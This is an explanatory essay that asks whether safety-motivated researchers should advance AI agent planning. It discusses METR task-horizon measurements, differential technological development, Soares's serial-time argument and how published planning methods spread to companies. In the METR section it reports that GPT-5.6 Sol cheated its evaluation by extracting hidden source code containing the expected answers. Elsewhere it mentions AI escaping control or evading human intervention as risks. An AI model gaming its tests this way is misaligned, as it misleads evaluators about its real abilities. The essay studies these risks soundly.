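# Should safety-motivated researchers advance agent planning and world modeling?

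## What planning and world modeling mean for AI agents, and what it is to advance them

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, observing the results and acting again. The best-known agents today are language-model agents, which run a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by considering its consequences before acting. A world model is whatever the system uses to predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions.

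Companies that sell agents do much of the research on planning and world modeling, but some of it comes from people who entered the field because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by escaping human control. People who share this worry disagree about whether they should do this work. Supporters say that companies will build planning agents anyway, that people can supervise an agent more easily if they can read its plans, and that nobody can test for dangerous behavior using agents that aren't capable enough to show it. Opponents reply that skill in pursuing a distant goal is what would make a badly directed agent dangerous, and that every improvement leaves less time to prepare safeguards. Much of the dispute is about whether agent research can serve differential technological development, the attempt to speed up protective technologies and delay dangerous ones.

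Speed matters more now that agents help build their successors. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent August to October 2026 examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that roughly 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot verify much of this. If the estimate is even roughly right, an agent that plans better also speeds up work on the next agent.

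### Moving a database

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database from an old server to a new one.

In the simplest setup, the agent works step by step. The code and prompts around the model, called the scaffold, send it the instruction and a list of tools. The model replies with a command, such as one to list the database's tables. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output, and the model chooses its next command based on that output. Later commands export the tables, copy the file to the new server, load it, and point the company's website there. Nothing in this loop requires the model to look more than one command ahead. If customers place orders during the copying, the new server will lack those orders, and the agent will find out only after the switch, if at all.

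Now suppose the scaffold requires a written plan before it runs anything. The model proposes to find every program that uses the database, take a backup and check that it restores, and then have the new server copy each change as it happens. In the middle of the night, it will halt new orders for a few minutes, compare the two copies and switch to the new server. The scaffold gives the model these steps one at a time and requests a revised plan if one fails. The claim that readable plans make agents safer starts from the fact that an administrator can read the plan and remove a step.

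A sensible plan can still be based on a wrong idea of what a command does, so in a third version the agent predicts the result of each command before running it. It predicts that the export will lock the orders table for forty minutes and take the shop offline, so it looks for another way. Later it predicts that both servers will hold 8.2 million records. If the new one holds 7.9 million, the agent has a reason to stop.

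These predictions come from the agent's world model, which can take different forms. A developer might train a separate neural network on records of commands and their results, or give the agent a spare copy of the database to try commands on. Often the language model itself serves as the world model, prompted to use its knowledge of databases to predict what a command will do. Formally, a world model estimates P(s′ | s, a), the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The agent plans by using those estimates to pick a sequence of actions whose predicted end state fits the goal.

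Search is a systematic way of doing this, in which the agent generates many candidate sequences, predicts where each leads and keeps the best. Five plausible commands at each of ten steps make 5^10 sequences, nearly ten million, so a practical search has to abandon unpromising branches early, using its predictions to choose which ones. Small prediction errors also add up. A world model that is right about each step 95% of the time gets all ten steps right only about 60% of the time, if the errors are independent.

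### Designed and learned planning

In the second and third versions, a programmer wrote the scaffold to make the agent plan. Developers can also get planning without designing it. In end-to-end training, they let a model attempt whole tasks, such as thousands of database moves. They reward the attempts that end with a working database and adjust the model so that whatever it did in those attempts becomes more likely. If attempts that begin with a backup succeed more often, the model will learn to begin with a backup. Its plan may appear fully or partly in the text it produces while reasoning, or may never exist as a separate object that anyone could inspect.

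Learned planning appears to dominate in the leading agents of 2026, although the evidence is indirect. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in October 2025 that developers of all major general-purpose models now use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to improve reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, credits pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment research. But a launch announcement is not a controlled comparison, and OpenAI updated its Codex harness (another word for scaffold) at the same time to make the model faster at operating a computer.

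Scaffolds still matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a test that puts an agent in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7% under the standard setup and 99.9% under one that let it keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next. By this account, the better setup preserved the model's own thinking rather than supplying a plan. That is consistent with scaffolds mostly providing memory and tools while the model does its own planning, but one benchmark cannot show how the work is divided in commercial agents generally.

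### How long a task agents can complete

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the most familiar measure of progress in agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve relating success to human time. One way to write such a curve is

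p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) the agent's chance of success, h the 50% horizon and β the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. With β = 1 the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The figure is not the time an agent spends working, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It also does not mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on each task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

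Horizons have grown fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an increase from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When METR (2026) introduced its current task suite in January, it put the doubling time at 196 days over the full series and 89 days since 2024. Kwa and colleagues thought the growth came mainly from greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. Better planning therefore raises the horizon, but so do other improvements, so the horizon doesn't measure planning alone.

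The more recent estimates are uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and warned that its task suite is unreliable above 16 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours" and that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long.

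METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it exploiting bugs in the test environment. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depends on how such attempts are scored: 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) if they count as failures, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if they are discarded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust.

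Developers have since released newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional assignments. Three days after the release, METR published its next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

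A horizon of 16 hours would be weaker evidence than one might hope that an agent could handle the database move. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelance contractor who lacks the context that regular staff have. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of the measure, quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work: software scores the results, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and few tasks penalize mistakes. A live database move differs from METR's tasks on nearly all of these points. It may need the cooperation of several teams and must fit into a few minutes of downtime, and one wrong command can destroy records.

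Data from inside the companies suggest that the gap is large. OpenAI reported in November that its coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Those figures suggest a 50% horizon near two hours on that work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with 4 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's chart. He adjusted the OpenAI number upward to account for ambiguous or impossible assignments. Part of the gap depends on whose working time is used to measure task length, because an expert in a field may finish in a fraction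 of the time a generally skilled programmer needs. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

Not everyone close to the measurements thinks they overstate what agents can do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member guessed early in 2026 that horizons on METR's kind of software task would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. That guess and Naam's figures can both be right, since they concern different work. Both sides agree that agents are improving rapidly, but it is unclear how much of that improvement carries over to tasks like the database move.

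### What counts as advancing agents

People who argue about "advancing" planning and world modeling often have different activities in mind. At least five deserve separate treatment.

The most direct way to advance planning and world modeling is to invent new methods. For example, a researcher might devise a search procedure that identifies which sequences of commands would lose customer records before an agent runs them. Once the procedure is public, anyone can build it into an agent, including one that breaks into other people's databases.

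Making agents reliable means making their performance consistent and predictable, which is different from raising their average score. GPT-5 lacked this consistency on the tasks where it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. A company could plan around an agent that always handles small databases and always stops at large ones, even if it succeeded no more often overall than an erratic agent.

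Some researchers build strong agents in order to test models. A model that could move a database unattended may fail to do so in a test because its scaffold is poor. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. METR tries each new model on a small set of development tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures before the main test. This work is meant to measure the model, but it can also produce a better agent.

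Researchers can build a benchmark without building a new agent. They write tasks and a way to score them, such as fifty databases to move and a program that checks for lost records. Outsiders can then follow progress, and developers can train agents to score higher on the benchmark.

Evaluators also choose whether to publish what agents can do, since they could keep their results private or share them only with governments. Published results can reach many people. Witkin quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who says that METR's benchmark first introduced many people to the argument that AI will matter a great deal. Such publicity may attract investors as well as alarm legislators.

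A single organization can do several of these things, as METR does when it writes tasks, tunes scaffolds and releases the scores. But an argument for one of them does not by itself justify the others. Someone can consistently fund a benchmark while thinking it reckless to publish a new search method, or want stronger agents for testing but object to releasing them.

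## Differential technological development as a test for research

People who work on AI safety usually judge each of these activities by whether it serves differential technological development. The term comes from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, a 2002 survey of the ways humanity could destroy itself. Bostrom wanted to speed up beneficial technologies, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted researchers to promote vaccines and sensors and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

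Bostrom started from two premises. He thought people probably couldn't prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because some country or company would break any ban. He also thought people could affect how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives an example of why the order matters. Nothing forced people to invent vaccines only after they began crossing oceans, and inventing them earlier could have prevented massive pandemics in the New World.

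The first premise fits some kinds of planning research better than others. Sandberg reviews past bans and concludes that they can work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. They tend to fail when small groups can develop the technology cheaply and have strong reasons to do so. A new scaffold needs little more than a programmer and access to a language model, so a ban on scaffolds would be very hard to enforce. Training a leading model takes a data center, which inspectors could find.

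Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be worth having, like a lock that won't stop a determined burglar. Even without a direct ban, public opposition seems to have stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop. If Nielsen is right, a researcher who keeps a planning method private may do some good even if someone else publishes it a year later.

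### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Bostrom's definition does not specify how one technology protects against another. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways. A safety technology modifies a risky technology so that it does less harm, as carbon capture does for a fossil fuel power plant. A defensive technology reduces the risk without modifying its source, as a vaccine does for a virus. A substitute, such as solar power, provides benefits similar to those of the risky technology with less risk.

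A better planner could be any of these, depending on how people use it. Suppose a developer gives the database agent a planner that writes out each step and waits for an administrator's approval. This modifies the agent, so it counts as a safety technology, provided the agent follows the plan and the administrator reads it. People may not use a safeguard even after it is installed. In the 1960s, the United States began adding coded locks to nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorized use, but Sandberg notes that the military resented them and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

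A security team might instead use the planner to find and close routes an intruder could take through a company's network. But intruders can also use it to find those routes. Bostrom regarded developments that help attack and defense equally as neutral for security, except when a responsible country makes them and gains an advantage over potential enemies. That exception doesn't support publishing a planner, because publication gives everyone access to it.

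The planner could also be part of a substitute for agents trained end to end, one whose planning process is designed and readable. This reduces risk only if customers give up the riskier agent. A substitute that starts out behind can still win them over. Solar power was once uncompetitive, but Sandberg reports that the price of solar modules fell by 20% with every doubling of the total shipped. However, a readable agent could also improve its competitor, which solar panels don't do for coal plants. Developers can take a good search procedure from the readable agent and use it to train the agent it was supposed to replace.

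Sandberg expects the approach to work best for technologies whose effects are mainly direct, and less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict. A planner that works on any task is a general-purpose technology. A program that only checks whether a database command will lose records is much closer to what he recommends.

### Why a ratio is not enough

According to the research group Convergence Analysis, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied Bostrom's idea to AI. They recommended that progress on AI safety outpace progress on AI capability, so that the first superhuman AI people develop is safe. Some researchers apply a simpler rule, the ratio test, to their own projects. Under this test, a project is worthwhile if it advances safety more than capabilities. These researchers therefore accept some capability spillover, meaning that part of a safety-motivated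 result makes AI systems in general more capable.

A project's safety benefit and its capability spillover can be compared only in the same unit. Suppose a planner helps administrators catch 20% more dangerous steps and also raises agents' success rate on long tasks by 10%. Dividing 20 by 10 doesn't show whether the world is safer. A better unit is the change in the probability of a catastrophe. If the help to administrators lowers that probability by 0.02 percentage points and the spillover raises it by 0.03, the project does net harm despite its apparent two-to-one advantage.

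Even with a common unit, the ratio doesn't measure the size of the net benefit. A project that lowers risk by 0.010 points and raises it by 0.001 has a ratio of ten and a net benefit of 0.009. One that lowers risk by 0.10 and raises it by 0.05 has a ratio of only two, but its net benefit of 0.05 is more than five times as large. The ratio is still useful as a margin of error. The smaller project remains beneficial even if the spillover is nine times the estimate, while the larger one has no net benefit if the spillover is twice the estimate.

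A researcher also has to compare the project with other uses of the same time, which may reduce risk just as much without any spillover. Convergence Analysis points out that reducing risk is different from doing good overall. People may benefit greatly from agents that can move databases or run experiments, and a calculation of catastrophic risk leaves those benefits out.

### Soares's serial-time model

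Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized the ratio test in *a note about differential technological development* (2022). He had heard researchers argue that their work was good on net because it advanced alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) more than it advanced capabilities. Soares thought most such work did more harm than good, and used a toy model to explain why.

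Suppose aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 person-years into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 fall into four chunks of 25 years each. Within a chunk, each step depends on the one before, so extra people can't speed it up. Four researchers could work on the chunks at the same time, but alignment would still take at least 25 years.

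If AGI is 26 years away, they finish with a year to spare. A project that completes all 900 years of parallel work but brings AGI forward by two years would do very well on the ratio test, since it does 90% of the alignment work. But AGI would then arrive after 24 years, when each of the four chunks still needs another year, so in the model the project is fatal.

As a rule of thumb, Soares treats observing the behavior of current systems as parallel work, because many people can do it at once, and developing new concepts for thinking about minds as serial work. Testing whether people can understand agents' plans would be mostly parallel, so Soares would be reluctant to trade even a little time for it.

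The choice of 26 years does a lot of work in this example. Losing two years is fatal only if AGI would otherwise arrive between 25 and 27 years from now. If it is 40 years away, 38 years are enough. If it is ten years away, the serial work won't be ready in either case, and protecting two years of it achieves nothing. When the arrival time T is uncertain, the added risk from losing two years is

P(25 ≤ T < 27)

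If AGI has a 3% chance of arriving in each of those years, the loss adds 6 percentage points. But few planning projects could bring AGI forward by close to two years. On the same assumptions, a project that brings it forward by a day adds about 0.008 points, which a modest safety gain might outweigh. People who expect AGI within ten years can use Soares's argument only if they believe the serial work takes less than ten years.

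### Is serial time the bottleneck?

Several commenters on Soares's post questioned whether alignment depends so heavily on serial work. One pointed out that his examples came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering is easier to divide among many people, as the rapid technological progress during wars suggests. A defender of the model replied that alignment isn't a well-specified engineering problem yet. Once researchers know how to solve it in principle, many engineers can help, but somebody has to invent the framework first.

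Another commenter doubted that people need a complete theory before AGI arrives. A less rigorous "craft" of alignment might be good enough for systems about as capable as humans, and those systems could help align their successors. For this to work, alignment methods must stay ahead of capabilities at every stage, which would probably require developers to agree not to build systems they can't align.

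This reply has become more plausible since 2022, because agents now do a substantial share of the research at AI companies. Agents might even shorten work that has to be done in sequence. An AI researcher that thinks ten times as fast as a person could in principle finish a 25-year chain of reasoning in two and a half years. But similar systems would speed up capability research too, perhaps sooner, because that research is easier to score automatically. People would also need a way to check whether the AI's new concepts were right.

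The distinction between serial and parallel work also applies to building AGI. If a planning project contributes only to the parallel part of capability research, and progress toward AGI is limited by something else, the project may not bring AGI closer. The commenter who raised this point suspected that Soares thinks little serial work remains before AGI, in which case extra capability researchers would speed up its arrival.

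Another objection is that the date of AGI may matter less than what happens around it. One commenter cared more about how long people have between understanding the basic shape of the systems that will lead to AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The commenter guessed that each doubling of this interval could be worth 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future, and that keeping deployed systems close to the limit of what is technically possible might lengthen it. That would be a reason to build better agents now. Another participant asked why such research wouldn't bring superintelligence forward just as much, and the thread contains no convincing answer. A third expected people to build superintelligence before they understood its basic shape, which would make the interval negative.

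None of these replies shows that serial time is unimportant, and nobody has measured how much of alignment is serial. Soares's argument also holds with much smaller numbers than the ones he chose. If the slowest piece of essential safety work takes five years and can't be hurried, then no amount of parallel research can make up for a month lost near the end of those five years.

### Objections to the test itself

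Even when both sides are measured as changes in risk, researchers can still choose estimates that favor their own work. Most of a planning project's possible safety benefits lie in the future, so its author can nearly always describe a future in which it improves safety. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, claimed it would make war impossible. Bostrom himself listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it could help with other dangers such as self-replicating nanomachines. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify work on superintelligence as differential technological development, although he finds it plausible that superintelligence will prove essential for reducing other risks.

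Nielsen has also heard some informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive and others call them "obviously" offensive. Even a shield against nuclear missiles is ambiguous. Many analysts feared that Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less reason to fear retaliation.

Because of this ambiguity, Nielsen asks for regular reassessment by independent people with different backgrounds, possibly using prediction markets. Sandbrink and colleagues want governments and funders to use the approach to generate options and then examine those options more broadly. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version of their paper, concludes that people can sometimes anticipate a technology's effects well enough to act. Sandberg thinks this is easier when a technology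 improves in small steps or spreads slowly. Agents improve in small steps, but they spread quickly because they are software.

Outside review is especially useful before publication, because a single group can release a method to everyone. Suppose ten groups independently discover a harmful planning method and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Sandberg calls this problem the "unilateralist's curse". The groups can reduce this risk by comparing their estimates before any publishes.

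Another objection is that concern about spillover pushes researchers toward harmless but useless work. Research is least likely to improve AI agents when it has no bearing on how they work, but then it is also unlikely to help anyone control them. A serious proposal for aligning a planning agent may have to describe in detail how the agent chooses its goals and predicts outcomes. Researchers who can discuss these details only in private get less criticism and fewer collaborators. Avoiding spillover may also delay a planning method by only a few months if a company would have discovered it anyway, while the accompanying safety result might be delayed by years.

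Counting changes in risk deals with part of this, since a useless project has a safety gain of zero. This method can also favor a project with considerable spillover if others would soon have produced the capability anyway. Soares was more positive about theoretical agent research that might advance capabilities, partly because he thought it addressed the serial part of alignment. He still wanted researchers to avoid publishing large advances. An unusual idea is less likely to shorten the time to AGI, but it could do so by a lot, because nobody else was about to think of it.

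"Capabilities" may also be too broad a category. A commenter on Soares's post argued that the arrival of AGI depends almost entirely on scaling (training larger models with more computing power), so research on prompts or on the inner workings of models would hardly affect it. But the commenter made an exception for work on making agents goal-directed, which seemed both very dangerous for timelines and necessary for any aligned AI. Planning research falls largely within that exception. Another reader raised a similar difficulty with scalable oversight, the set of methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. Many of these methods make models more capable if they work well.

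The test is more useful when researchers name the specific capability. An agent that can predict that an export will lock a database table is less worrying than one that can pursue a goal for weeks while getting around every obstacle, including human attempts to intervene. But a method developed to improve the first capability may also improve the second. Researchers can look for this by testing the method on unrelated tasks or checking whether scores on a safety benchmark rise with models' general ability.

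### What to estimate for a planning project

Someone considering a planning project could begin by estimating these quantities:

- Safety gain, S: the number of percentage points by which the project would lower the risk of catastrophe, allowing for the chance that it fails or that developers ignore it. As Nielsen stresses, making one AI system safe doesn't make other people's systems safe.
- Spillover, M: the number of months by which the project would bring dangerous AI closer if nobody else were going to find the same method.
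- Counterfactual shares, k_s and k_c: the fractions of the safety gain and of the spillover that would not have happened without the project.
- Timing, c: the number of percentage points of risk added by each lost month. This depends on which safety work is still unfinished, and on clawback, the share of the lost time that slower progress later gives back. The safety result must also arrive before people need it, or S is zero.

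The two counterfactual shares can be very different. Nielsen observes that markets supply safety well when customers suffer obvious and immediate harm. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in their first year, and competing manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. A company that loses customer records also notices quickly, so it will probably pay for an agent that prevents this whether or not safety researchers help. It has less reason to pay for protection against harm that falls on outsiders or takes years to appear.

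Putting the estimates together gives

net reduction in risk = k_s·S − k_c·M·c

A project to build a search procedure that rejects plans likely to destroy records might have these illustrative values: a safety gain S of 0.02 points, a spillover M of half a month, and an added risk c of 0.1 points per lost month. If half the safety gain and a tenth of the spillover are counterfactual, the gain lowers risk by 0.010 points and the spillover raises it by 0.005, so the project is worthwhile. If companies would have produced nine tenths of the safety gain anyway, the reduction is only 0.002 points and the project does harm. It also does harm with the original shares if each lost month adds 0.25 points of risk, as Soares's model implies for a 3% annual chance of AGI arriving at the critical time.

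None of these quantities is easy to estimate, but there is historical evidence about k_c, because researchers have published planning methods for years and companies have either adopted them or developed their own.

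## How published planning methods reached commercial agents

A company's engineers may build their own version of a planning method from a paper or reuse the released code, or the company may hire the researchers who wrote the paper. Sometimes the company documents the link by naming the method in a technical report or crediting the code. More often, the only evidence is that a product works in a similar way. Its developers could have taken the idea from the paper, thought of it themselves, or trained a model that learned the same behavior.

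Five methods published between 2022 and 2024 have left different amounts of evidence: chain-of-thought prompting, ReAct, Tree of Thoughts, Reflexion and SWE-agent.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

Early language models usually answered questions right away. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps first. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. One test question was how many apples a cafeteria had after starting with 23, using 20 and buying 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the working, it subtracted 20 from 23, added 6 and got 9.

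On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the method raised the score of Google's PaLM model from about 18% to nearly 60%. To test whether the reasoning itself mattered, Wei and colleagues tried having a model print a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning, and tried putting the reasoning after the answer. Both barely changed the score. The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

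"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" came entirely from Google researchers, so one large developer had the method from the start. OpenAI used chain-of-thought prompting for the GSM8K score in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. When it announced its o1 model in September 2024, it wrote that reinforcement learning had taught the model to improve its chain of thought. By then OpenAI had also hired Jason Wei, the paper's first author, who worked on o1, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI learned from the paper and how much from Wei himself.

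The idea predates the paper. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, describes earlier work by Nye and colleagues on "scratchpads", where models wrote down intermediate computations. According to the essay *NN Inner Monologue*, hobbyists using GPT-3 and the text game AI Dungeon discovered the technique even earlier, in July 2020. GPT-3 failed at most simple multiplication problems, but users could get the right answer by inventing a character who worked through the problem in dialogue.

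Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, cites this history as a reason to doubt that such innovations depend on particular people. He says that several people found chain of thought independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI staff had discussed it before training GPT-3. The technique is easy to stumble on. In 2022, other researchers got much of the benefit without worked examples, just by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step".

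Even if the discovery was inevitable, it could have come earlier or later. About eighteen months passed between the hobbyists' finds and the Google paper. One critic of Christiano argues that this gap slowed AI progress drastically, because companies trained models to reason in writing only after the method became widely known. Christiano replies that the delay had almost no effect. He thinks the trick failed to spread because few people had access to GPT-3 and it didn't work very well yet, and that it became popular about when models were good enough to use it. The size threshold that Wei and colleagues found fits this account only loosely, since GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020.

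In the same 2023 exchange, Christiano asked what large improvement had come from training models to reason this way, since he didn't think ChatGPT used it. *NN Inner Monologue* already credited such training with large gains, and o1 later made the gains hard to dispute. So the method mattered more than Christiano suggested, but he may still be right that nobody could have delayed it for long. By January 2022, the scratchpad work and the hobbyists' transcripts were public, so withholding one more paper would probably have delayed companies by months at most.

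### ReAct and Tree of Thoughts

A model that only reasons can't check its facts along the way. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, prompted a model to alternate between thoughts and actions. It writes a thought, takes an action such as searching Wikipedia, reads the result and thinks again. Formally, they enlarged the agent's set of actions from A to

Â = A ∪ L

where A contains actions that affect the outside world and L contains pieces of language. A thought from L changes nothing except the text that the model sees when it chooses its next step. The agent moving a database might write that customers are still placing orders, and then halt orders before it copies anything.

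Given only one or two examples, ReAct beat agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. It did worse than chain of thought on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, answering 27.4% correctly against 29.4%. In a sample of failures that Yao and colleagues read, invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But ReAct made more reasoning errors, and it sometimes got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

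*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later questioned whether the alternation helps. It traced ReAct's performance on tasks like ALFWorld to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could spoil the result. If this is right, companies that copied ReAct got a convenient way to organize an agent, and the planning ability came mostly from the model.

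ReAct spread partly through its public code and through LangChain, a popular open-source toolkit for building agents, which included a version that programmers could use without reading the paper. Google had the idea early, since five of the seven authors worked there and the first author, Shunyu Yao, was an intern there. There is weaker evidence that ReAct influenced other companies' leading agents. In 2025 Anthropic gave its Claude models "interleaved thinking", which lets them reason between uses of a tool. This is ReAct's pattern, but the similarity doesn't show that Anthropic got it from ReAct. Before ReAct appeared, OpenAI had built WebGPT, which browsed the web to answer questions, and had trained it by imitation and reinforcement learning instead of relying on prompts.

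Yao was also first author of *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), which searches over many paths, whereas ReAct follows one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the method with the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13. The model proposes three first steps and rates the chance of making 24 from the numbers left after each as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program drops the impossible branches and expands the most promising ones. On one successful branch, the model subtracts 4 from 10, leaving 6, 9 and 13. It then subtracts 9 from 13, leaving 6 and 4, and multiplies these to get 24. If a branch fails, the program can return to an earlier step and try another.

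GPT-4 solved 4% of these puzzles with chain-of-thought prompting and 74% with Tree of Thoughts. The method also did better on creative writing and small crosswords, but *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) points out that exploring so many steps takes a lot of computing power each time the model runs. Tree of Thoughts also needs a way to judge partial solutions, which is fairly easy when three small numbers remain but much harder halfway through a database migration.

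Tree of Thoughts depended even less on one group than chain of thought did. Computer scientists have used tree search since the 1950s, and the paper cites Newell, Shaw and Simon's early problem-solving program. Jieyi Long published a similar method under almost the same name in the same week of May 2023. Another group published a search method that month in which a language model served as its own world model. The paper's only link to products is resemblance. Google describes its Deep Think mode as generating many ideas in parallel and revising or combining them, an approach that could owe as much to older search methods as to this paper.

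### Reflexion and SWE-agent

Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion in 2023, which lets an agent learn from failure without any change to the model. The agent attempts a task, and a test or another model checks the result. If the attempt fails, the agent writes a short note on what went wrong, and the scaffold adds the note to the prompt for the next attempt. For example, an agent that lost orders while practicing a database move might note that it should have stopped new orders before copying the data. Reflexion solved 91% of the short programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

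Reflexion needs a clear signal of failure and another chance, which a practice copy of a database offers and a live one often doesn't. *Tree of Thoughts* cites a closely related 2023 paper on teaching language models to debug their own code. When OpenAI announced o1, it said the model had learned to recognize and correct its mistakes through reinforcement learning. Reflexion relies instead on written notes between attempts, so the link is again one of resemblance.

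SWE-agent, which John Yang and colleagues at Princeton released in 2024, improved the model's tools instead of its reasoning. They argued that a language model needs an interface designed for it, much as programmers need a good editor. Their file viewer showed about a hundred lines at a time, searches returned short summaries, and the editor rejected changes that would break the program's syntax. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent fixed 12.5% of the software problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, up from a previous best of 3.8%. On a subset of these problems, it fixed 18%, compared with 11% for the same model with only an ordinary command line.

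The clearest case of code reaching a company is Anthropic's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench. Anthropic wrote that it used the SWE-agent framework as a foundation for its agent code. The test logs labeled each step as a thought, an action or an observation, which are ReAct's terms. Anthropic also urged developers to put more care into designing tools for models. But its account covers a test scaffold and doesn't show how much of the code, if any, went into products.

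Yao was an author of four of the five papers, and OpenAI hired him in 2024. A researcher deciding whether to publish a planning method therefore also has to consider that the paper may lead to a job building agents full time, which would give a company work it can't get from a paper or a code repository.

### What training has absorbed

Results in the early papers already suggested that training would replace prompting. When Yao and colleagues prompted smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct did worst of the four methods they compared. After they trained the models on just 3,000 successful ReAct transcripts, ReAct did best, and the trained 8-billion-parameter model outperformed every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model. The prompt had mostly demonstrated a behavior that the model could learn.

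Chain of thought went furthest in this direction, from a trick for users to something developers train into models, so users no longer need to supply worked examples. Reflexion's self-criticism followed a similar path. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model rewarded mainly for correct answers began to re-examine its own steps without being told to. DeepSeek also tried a form of tree search but reported that it was unsuccessful, partly because language offers too many possible next steps. This is evidence against explicit search in one company's training, though developers may still use it where partial solutions are easy to score.

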